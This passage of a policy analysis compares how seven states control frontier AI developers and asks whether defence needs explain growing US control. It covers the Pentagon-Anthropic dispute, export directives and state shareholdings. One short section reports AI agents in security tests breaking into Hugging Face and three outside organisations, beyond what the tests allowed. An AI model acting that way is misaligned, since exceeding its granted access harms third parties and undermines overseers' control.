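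The state's influence over chip purchases has been less consistent. In January 2026 officials asked some companies to stop ordering Nvidia's H200 chips while the government considered rules favouring Chinese ones, according to CNA's *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips*. The Trump administration had agreed to allow the exports only weeks earlier. But Beijing had still not imposed a complete ban on American chips by October. By then, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered over 3 million of another Nvidia chip, worth more than $35 billion at list prices, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). Nvidia warned that it might not be able to deliver them.

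American rules also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. The same three firms were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers because of new American restrictions, according to Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026), which quotes Reuters. Chinese manufacturers already had 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips, by an estimate cited in The Decoder. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change results from Chinese control and how much from American control.

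China's most routine power over AI models has little to do with the army. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to follow rules on political content, and the internet regulator can require a security assessment and registration. The state therefore has a regular say over release, which the American government lacks, but it introduced the rules mainly because it worried about what citizens might read.

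The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Officials can influence a private company through registration, purchasing, access to computing power and party channels, so they have less need to own it. A takeover could also drive away researchers and slow new products. The article predicts that Beijing would consider nationalisation only in unusual circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan, an indispensable company that resists guidance, or evidence that an American laboratory has crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. Even then, it predicts that tighter licensing and compulsory access to models would come first.

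### Israel, Ukraine and South Korea

Countries with conscription can move skilled people into the army, but conscription doesn't give them data centres. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI sovereignty partly by the share of its AI computing power that comes from national sources. A country that ran 80 per cent of its AI on foreign clouds would score 0.2 on this measure. Clancy and Naugle give no scores for real countries, but the measure helps explain why a country can have a large army and little control over frontier AI.

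Israel drafts most Jewish men and women and called up about 300,000 reservists after the Hamas attack of October 2023. It has since fought in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran. Its arms industry is large, but most of its technology companies still work for civilian customers. AI21 Labs in Tel Aviv develops language models, though not at the frontier.

Many Israeli technology founders served in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and the reserve system can call technology employees back into service. In March 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that the unit had built a language model using intercepted Palestinian communications. They reported that reservists from technology companies, including some AI21 employees, had helped. The army gained their skills without taking any power over their employers' products.

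Israel's dependence on foreign companies became clear in 2025. In August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September withdrew some storage and AI services from a unit of the defence ministry. The unit had reportedly moved its data within days of the article. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli government.

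Israel could not pressure Microsoft to continue service as easily as Washington could pressure an American company. It could look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did, or negotiate guarantees of service in advance. Its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, called Project Nimbus, reportedly bars the companies from denying service to particular government bodies.

Ukraine faced the most direct threat of any country considered here. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine declared martial law, barred most men of military age from leaving and mobilised much of its industry for war. It made more than 2 million drones in 2024, and private firms now build most of its drones. Firms that the government classes as critical can protect some of their staff from call-up, so officials can help or hurt a technology company by granting or refusing this status, without seizing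 its property.

Even so, Ukraine became more dependent on foreign technology. A week before the invasion, parliament allowed government data to move to foreign clouds, where Russian missiles could not reach it. In 2025 the government and the telephone company Kyivstar chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for a national language model. They could run and adapt Gemma themselves, but Google had decided how to train it and whether to publish it.

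Ukraine does have a lot of combat data. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered about 2 million hours of drone footage from the front, which developers can use to train models to recognise vehicles or judge how well weapons work. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said allies would be able to train their AI on Ukraine's combat data. The state can set conditions on that access, which gives it some influence over specialised military models, but the footage is much less useful for training a general-purpose chatbot.

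South Korea has faced a threat from North Korea since the armistice of 1953. It exports tanks, artillery and aircraft, though most of its industry remains civilian. Men must serve in the military for at least 18 months, but some science graduates can instead spend three years at a laboratory or company approved by the government. The government can therefore use conscription to direct scarce technical staff towards chosen firms. American draft deferments once had a similar effect.

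The South Korean government has more influence over what companies train than the American government does, mainly because it helps fund the training. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams for a national programme worth about 530 billion won ($380 million). It offered them chips, data and money to build models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped two teams. One was Naver, the country's largest search company, which failed a test of originality because its model relied on a component from China's Alibaba.

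A science ministry ran the competition, which had economic as well as strategic aims. The South Korean state gained some control over AI development through a civilian law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The act places safety duties on developers that use very large amounts of computing power for training, but it exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

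### France and the United Kingdom

France and the United Kingdom see Russia as their main military threat. Both are rearming, but neither has moved its economy to war production. The last French conscripts left the army in 2001, and the ten-month national service that President Emmanuel Macron announced in November 2025 is voluntary.

France has unusually broad legal powers for a country with a volunteer army. A law of August 2023 lets the government requisition people, goods and services when the country's essential activities, population or territory face a present or foreseeable threat. Owners receive compensation. Officials can also make defence companies hold stocks or put military orders first. In March 2024 the defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, threatened to use these powers to speed up missile production.

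The wording seems broad enough to cover a data centre and perhaps its engineers, which would go beyond the American Defense Production Act. But so far the government has dealt with Mistral, France's leading AI developer, by contract. Under a framework agreement announced in January 2026, all the armed forces and several related public bodies can use Mistral's models on computers that France controls. The agreement gives Mistral a customer that wants an alternative to American suppliers, and it gives France secure access to the models. It does not give France any public power to choose what Mistral trains or who else may have the models.

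The United Kingdom is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but Google bought the company in 2014, before Britain had a general system for reviewing such deals on security grounds. China, by contrast, acted against the Manus sale within days of the deal. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 now requires buyers to get approval for many AI acquisitions.

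Britain relies mainly on expertise. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science ministry, and its staff test models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Developers give it access voluntarily, sometimes before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not provided the early access the government expected, but by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

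The institute can warn ministers and help developers fix problems, but it cannot stop a release. The strongest government intervention in British access to a frontier model in 2026 was a US export directive, which took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. British users lost access too, although British testers had helped to examine the model's safeguards.

Britain and France will nationalise a supplier when defence depends on it and the price is low. In 2024 Britain's defence ministry paid about £20 million for a small factory in County Durham that makes specialised chips for military equipment. In 2025 France agreed to pay up to €410 million for the supercomputer business of Atos, whose machines help to simulate nuclear weapons. Neither purchase involved a company with a large civilian market, so the cases are weak evidence of what either state would do with a frontier developer.

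### Seven countries compared

| Country | Main threat | Soldiers | Industry | Developers | Control the state has exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rivalry with China, war with Iran | Volunteers | Mostly civilian | Most of the leaders | Excluded a supplier from defence work; restricted access to two models for 18 days |
| China | Possible war over Taiwan | Draft in law, mainly volunteers in practice | Mostly civilian, with wartime planning | Several close behind | Limits travel; ordered a sale undone; discourages some chip orders; registers chatbots |
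| Israel | Repeated wars since 2023 | Conscripts | Partly mobilised | None at the frontier | Uses reservists' skills and sets contract terms |
| Ukraine | Russian invasion | Conscripts | Heavily mobilised | None at the frontier | Sets terms for combat data; grants exemptions from call-up |
| South Korea | North Korea | Conscripts | Mostly civilian, large arms exports | Several, behind the leaders | Sets conditions for subsidised models; imposes civilian safety duties |
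| France | Russia | Volunteers | Some rearmament | Mistral, behind the leaders | Buys on agreed terms; has not used requisition on an AI developer |
| United Kingdom | Russia | Volunteers | Some rearmament | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | Tests models by agreement; reviews takeovers |

Conscription does not predict how much a government controls frontier AI development. The United States and China have restricted frontier companies the most, and both fill their armies mainly with volunteers. In Israel and South Korea, conscription affects where technical staff work but gives officials no authority over a model's release.

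Mobilisation and the level of threat explain government control no better. Ukraine is the most mobilised country in the table and faced the gravest danger, yet it has almost no power over the frontier models it uses. It needed technology quickly and took what foreign companies offered. Danger may give a government a stronger motive for control, but it can also leave it with less time and money to build its own technology.

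The type of regime matters more for the methods a government uses. No democracy in the table requires AI researchers at private companies to ask permission before going on holiday. Chinese officials also don't have to expect a court to overturn their orders, as a judge in California did with some of the Pentagon's. But democracies can also act forcefully. The United States caused a worldwide shutdown of two models, and the French parliament approved very broad requisition powers. According to the Cairo Review, China is still closer than the United States to steering its developers, but Washington is moving in that direction.

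Having a domestic developer fits the table best, provided the state also has legal authority over the company that owns it. Britain hosts a leading laboratory, but its owner is American. The United States and China both have leading or nearly leading developers and authority over their owners, and they are the two countries that have blocked a release or a sale. This pattern is partly true by definition, since a government cannot restrict a developer its country doesn't have, and it doesn't explain why a government chooses to act.

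### How little seven cases can prove

With seven countries and five possible causes, at least one cause is likely to fit by chance. Suppose only China stood out for its control of AI, and each of the five causes was present in just one country, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them would be present in China is 1 − (6/7)<sup>5</sup>, or about 54 per cent. China also differs from the others in population, language and many other respects, so a good fit would be very weak evidence that one-party rule explains its control of AI.

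The cases also influence one another. American export controls affect which chips Chinese companies buy, and China's reaction affects what the United States does next. American companies' decisions largely determine what Israel, Ukraine and Britain can use. Secrecy also biases the evidence, because private requests from intelligence agencies usually go unreported, while sales blocked by regulators make the news.

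Other countries could help to separate the causes of government control. Russia is authoritarian, has conscription and has moved much of its industry to war production, but its AI developers are well behind. If Russia controlled its developers as closely as China controls its own, regime type or war would look more important than having a leading developer. The United Arab Emirates is also authoritarian and has conscription, but it is rich enough to buy a lot of computing power and relies on American permission to import the best chips.

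Changes within one country are often better evidence than differences between countries, because more of the country's features stay the same. In March 2025 China advised AI executives not to visit the United States, and in September 2026 it restricted some of their families. Its ruling party and system of military service did not change in those eighteen months, so neither can by itself explain why the limits tightened. During that time, Beijing grew more afraid of losing staff and technology after the Manus sale, and its dispute with Washington over chips continued.

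## Is defence the cause of the growing control?

American officials usually cite national security when they tighten control over AI. This is weak evidence of their motives, because the laws they use generally require a security reason. A president who wanted to help an industry or punish a critic would also have to cite security to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) or a supply-chain risk designation.

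It is more useful to compare what we would expect to see if each possible cause were the main one.

| Possible cause | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Defence needs | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies lead, and controls follow military shortages and rivals' abilities |
| Fear of crime and accidents | Controls tighten after incidents and apply to Americans as well as foreigners, and civilian agencies run them |
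| Industrial policy | Economic departments lead, and the state supports firms that the armed forces hardly need |
| Partisan or personal conflict | Companies that behave alike get different treatment |
| Lobbying | Companies close to the government get the rules they asked for |

### Fear of crime and accidents

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the research group METR described in August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

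These disclosures came too late to explain the government's change of policy that spring. On 13 May, *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) already described an administration moving towards testing models, presumably because officials took the cyber risks seriously. The executive order on testing followed on 2 June and the export directive on 12 June.

After the break-ins, the administration mostly asked companies to regulate themselves. Under the voluntary September Accord, they are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The White House says the companies want the independent committee overseeing this work to meet by 31 January 2027. Fear of accidents may explain why the Accord covers models that seek access they should not have, but that fear has not yet given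 the government a new legal power.

Fear of crime is harder to separate from defence, because a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers can help a foreign army do the same. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the DPA's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, must prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". That wording covers both criminals and foreign states.

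The choice of agency favours the defence explanation. The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body that helps protect utilities and hospitals, had lost about 1,000 employees, a third of its staff. A government worried mainly about criminals would have had good reason to keep those employees. But the cuts came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the agency now plans to hire more than 300 people, so officials may have recognised the danger late.

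### The state as shareholder

Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries, and since January 2025 it has included buying shares. Hillman counts 48 deals worth $30.3 billion in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gives the terms of several deals, and Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy gives the size of the stake in MP Materials.

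| Company | Business | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chips | The Commerce Department provides up to $8.9 billion for about 10% |
| GlobalFoundries | Chips | The Commerce Department gets about 2% |
| MP Materials | Rare-earth magnets | The Pentagon buys $400 million of preferred shares, with a right to buy ordinary shares for ten years; the stake is about 15% |
| Trilogy Metals | Mineral exploration | The Pentagon pays $35.6 million for 10% |
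| U.S. Steel | Steel | A "golden share" lets the government veto some company decisions |

Defence explains some of these investments well. Missiles and fighter aircraft contain rare-earth magnets, and China dominates the production of these magnets. CFR's *The Shareholder State* argues that some mineral supplies are too important to national security, and too exposed to Chinese pressure, to leave entirely to private finance.

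Industrial policy better explains the programme as a whole. The Commerce Department made 29 of the 48 deals, and the strongest power in the table is over a steel maker. Some investments serve both purposes. For example, Intel's factories could reduce American dependence on Taiwan for both military and civilian chips.

None of the deals CBS News lists gives the government a share of a frontier developer, but President Trump told TIME in the autumn that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he cited the Intel deal as a model, although that deal gave the government no board seat. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that in the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising frontier developers.

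Trump's stated reason for buying into AI companies is mainly financial. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that he wants the American people to profit from the industry's success. The government's gain on Intel makes the idea attractive. Its stake was recently worth about $41 billion, more than four times what it paid, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A government that wanted shares for defence reasons would care more about voting rights and secure supply than about the share price.

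### Dividends and executive pay

The clearest use of defence to justify control over private companies has nothing to do with AI models. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), against arms makers that reward shareholders while delivering weapons late. Its opening section says they may not pay dividends or buy back their own shares until they produce better weapons on time and on budget. The instructions that follow are narrower:

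1. The defence secretary identifies contractors for critical weapons, supplies or equipment that are performing badly, investing too little or producing too slowly, and that have paid out money to shareholders in the meantime.

2. The contractor gets 15 days to offer a plan that its board has approved.

3. If the plan is inadequate, the secretary can seek remedies under the contract or the DPA.

New contracts must forbid such payouts during periods of poor performance and tie executives' bonuses to delivery and production. The secretary can also freeze executives' base salaries, apart from inflation adjustments, while officials review their bonuses.

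The order fits the defence explanation because it ties the restrictions to weapons production. It also shows how much control the Pentagon can have over a company that depends on its contracts. The new clauses are meant for all defence contractors, so they could eventually apply to an AI developer. But a developer with little defence income could refuse the contract, and the clauses would not let officials choose which models it trains.

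Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) treats the payout order, the shareholdings and the Anthropic ban as one pattern. All three increase federal influence over private companies, but their causes differ, so counting every case as evidence for the defence explanation would exaggerate its strength.

### A quarrel with Anthropic

If the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had been purely personal or partisan, officials would have accepted the same limits from a company they liked. OpenAI says it has similar limits, which is some evidence of unequal treatment, but its full contracts are not public.

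Officials' comments before the ban also suggest hostility. One complained that Anthropic was the most "ideological" of the AI laboratories, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Another said the Pentagon would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A court in California later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

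In October, 17 former national security officials argued that the designation was politically motivated. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they consider it a sign of pretext that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his decision four days before making the formal finding. But ministers often decide first and finish the paperwork later, and most of the signatories MeriTalk names are best known for serving Democratic presidents, so their opinion alone is not strong evidence.

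The Pentagon also had a genuine military concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon's evidence included a statement by Anthropic that a possible military operation would break the company's terms. The appeals court found the concern reasonable. However, it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, so its ruling is better evidence of how much freedom the law gives officials than of their motives.

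The timing helps to separate the two causes. In January, before the public quarrel, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for every AI contract. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that three other leading developers were negotiating over the same demand. Defence therefore explains the demand well, but conflict better explains the attempt to punish Anthropic across the civilian government and the wider economy, where a refusal by Claude could not have endangered soldiers.

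### What companies wanted

Lobbying is a plausible explanation for weak controls. Abiri describes how companies and politicians use rivalry with China to argue against regulation, and thinks the argument survives because it serves their interests. In a March 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle.

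The government's later choices largely suited the industry. Both the June order and the September Accord rely on voluntary cooperation. But the submissions show only what companies asked for. Trump might have chosen voluntary rules anyway, since he had already opposed limits on AI.

Lobbying explains the growth of control less well. No developer would have asked for an 18-day shutdown of its newest model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did ask for officials to have the power to block training runs, but the government has not adopted his plan.

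Closeness to the state could bring companies other advantages. OpenAI had discussed offering the government a 5 per cent stake, according to CoinGape. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank, told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in one of the teams. A developer might therefore accept a little state ownership, hoping for favourable treatment later. Defence needs do not explain why a company would make such an offer.

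### When fear of China prevents control

The Trump administration also uses military rivalry as a reason for less control, whereas in the defence explanation so far it has been a reason for more. In September Trump refused to slow AI development and said "Whoever wins AI wins" in defence of the American lead.

Abiri says this position assumes that a country that gets ahead can stay ahead, that regulation substantially slows its developers, and that the extra speed improves security more than the lost safeguards would have. He disputes all three. For example, he argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated models could give enemies the means to spread propaganda or make biological weapons.

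How much a rule slows developers depends on which step it delays. If American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a 30-day test before every release would reduce the lead in available models to six months, but the delay would not grow because each model would arrive just one month late. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build the next one could add up over successive models. If developers could not overlap the waits with other work, three generations of models would lose six to nine months, which is most or all of the seven-month lead.

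On this reasoning, a government afraid of China would accept short tests before release but resist limits on development. It would also restrict foreigners' access, since that denies rivals a model without slowing American training. The administration has done roughly this. But such an explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards, and because this one can account for both more control and less, it might fit whatever the government did.

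The administration's conduct also raises doubts about how much fear of China motivates it. It agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, which is hard to explain if its overriding aim is to stay ahead of China. Commercial interests probably influence its resistance to regulation too.

Fear of China can centralise power while reducing regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The ban, which never became law, would have moved decisions from the states to the federal government without requiring any federal rules.

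Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that safety and speed conflict less than the administration long assumed. Armed forces and companies will hesitate to adopt models they can't trust, so research into how models behave could help the United States use AI sooner. Frazier and Rozenshtein want the government to survey developers every quarter about their best models, including those used only internally.

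### A military that rents its technology

Government control over industry can also shrink. In the Second World War, American planners allocated materials and set prices and wages. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the government began giving up this kind of power in the late 1970s and gave it up faster in the 1980s and 1990s. It outsourced technology development, hoping competition would bring cheaper and faster innovation, and lost much of its own ability to make weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases.

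When defence budgets fell after the Cold War, arms makers merged into a few dominant firms. Competition declined, and costs did not fall as expected. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg credits private contracting with helping to protect the Cold War economy, but Toh and Mullins describe how the same policy can later cause a state to lose the skills it needs to supervise its suppliers.

Toh and Mullins's main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's intelligence and targeting platform. Palantir took over the Project Maven contract after Google withdrew. Taxpayers paid for the system's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces. The system holds a vast amount of data from military sensors and other sources. Toh and Mullins argue that renting such systems limits the military's control over the models and data behind life-and-death decisions.

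Replacing a supplier is difficult even when officials want to. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026), a Reuters article from two weeks after the designation, reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because it had used Claude to create prompts and automated tasks. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude had done. Others delayed the change because they expected the dispute to end.

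Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models by 10 September and that Maven had switched months earlier, Vincent reported. But later that autumn, people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the Pentagon had still been using it the previous week, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. By then the Pentagon had missed Hegseth's six-month deadline.

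This dependence did not give Anthropic enough power to make the Pentagon accept its two limits, and officials were willing to accept the drawbacks of leaving. The company's customers outside government mattered at least as much to its ability to refuse. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American store the day after Trump banned it from government. OpenAI reportedly lost some ChatGPT users after making its own Pentagon deal, so a developer can also lose customers by agreeing.

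Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI infrastructure, especially the systems that hold military data, while still buying commercial technology where it works well. The government is still far from having that ability. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers computing power and data. If defence had pushed the state to build substantial AI capacity of its own, we would expect a much smaller gap.

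### Whether competition restores the state's power

The Pentagon uses several suppliers to avoid depending on one. In February an official admitted that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. Yet Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to lift their usual restrictions for unclassified military use. Once officials could buy acceptable models elsewhere, refusing a contract could not give Anthropic control over what the armed forces did.

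Having several models ready also reduces the delay in switching between them. If changing supplier takes six months and the leading model changes every month or two, a military that uses one model at a time will usually be behind. Michael said some Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had an interest in praising the replacements, and one contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

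Competition helps the Pentagon only while suppliers' terms differ. If every leading developer refused to support autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to accept the limit, use weaker models or try to compel a developer to cooperate. It would face much the same choice if one company had a model that nobody could match. The NSA's use of Mythos after the designation shows how hard it is to exclude a supplier in that position.

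Competition between model developers also does little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. The Pentagon can replace the language model inside Maven, but Palantir keeps the platform that connects the model to military data. To improve its bargaining position, the Pentagon would need to own the data in a form that other companies' systems could use, and employ people who could move it.

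### How much defence explains

Defence needs explain most of the Pentagon's effort to control how it uses frontier models. Confidence in this is high because the Pentagon made the same demand of several developers, and began doing so before its public quarrel with Anthropic. Defence was probably also the main reason for excluding Claude from military work, but confidence in this is moderate because hostility towards the company was strong by then. The bans on civilian agencies using Claude and on contractors doing business with Anthropic unrelated to their military work resulted much more from the quarrel than from defence needs.

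Defence probably explains more than half of the growth in control over who can have a model, but confidence in this estimate is only moderate. The NSA's role and the restrictions on foreigners both fit this explanation. However, fear of criminal hacking would have justified similar tests, and the government has not published its detailed reasons for the June export directive. The case for defence as the main cause would be stronger if those reasons mainly concerned foreign intelligence services, and weaker if they mainly concerned ordinary criminals or Anthropic's conduct.

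**Development.** The government has hardly any direct control over how frontier models are trained, so there is very little for defence needs to explain. Confidence in this is high for publicly known powers, though secret arrangements could exist. Military demand has some indirect influence, for example when a developer trains a separate version of a model for the armed forces. Fear of losing to China has probably helped prevent compulsory limits on development, but confidence in how much it mattered is low, because AI companies were asking for the same freedom for commercial reasons.
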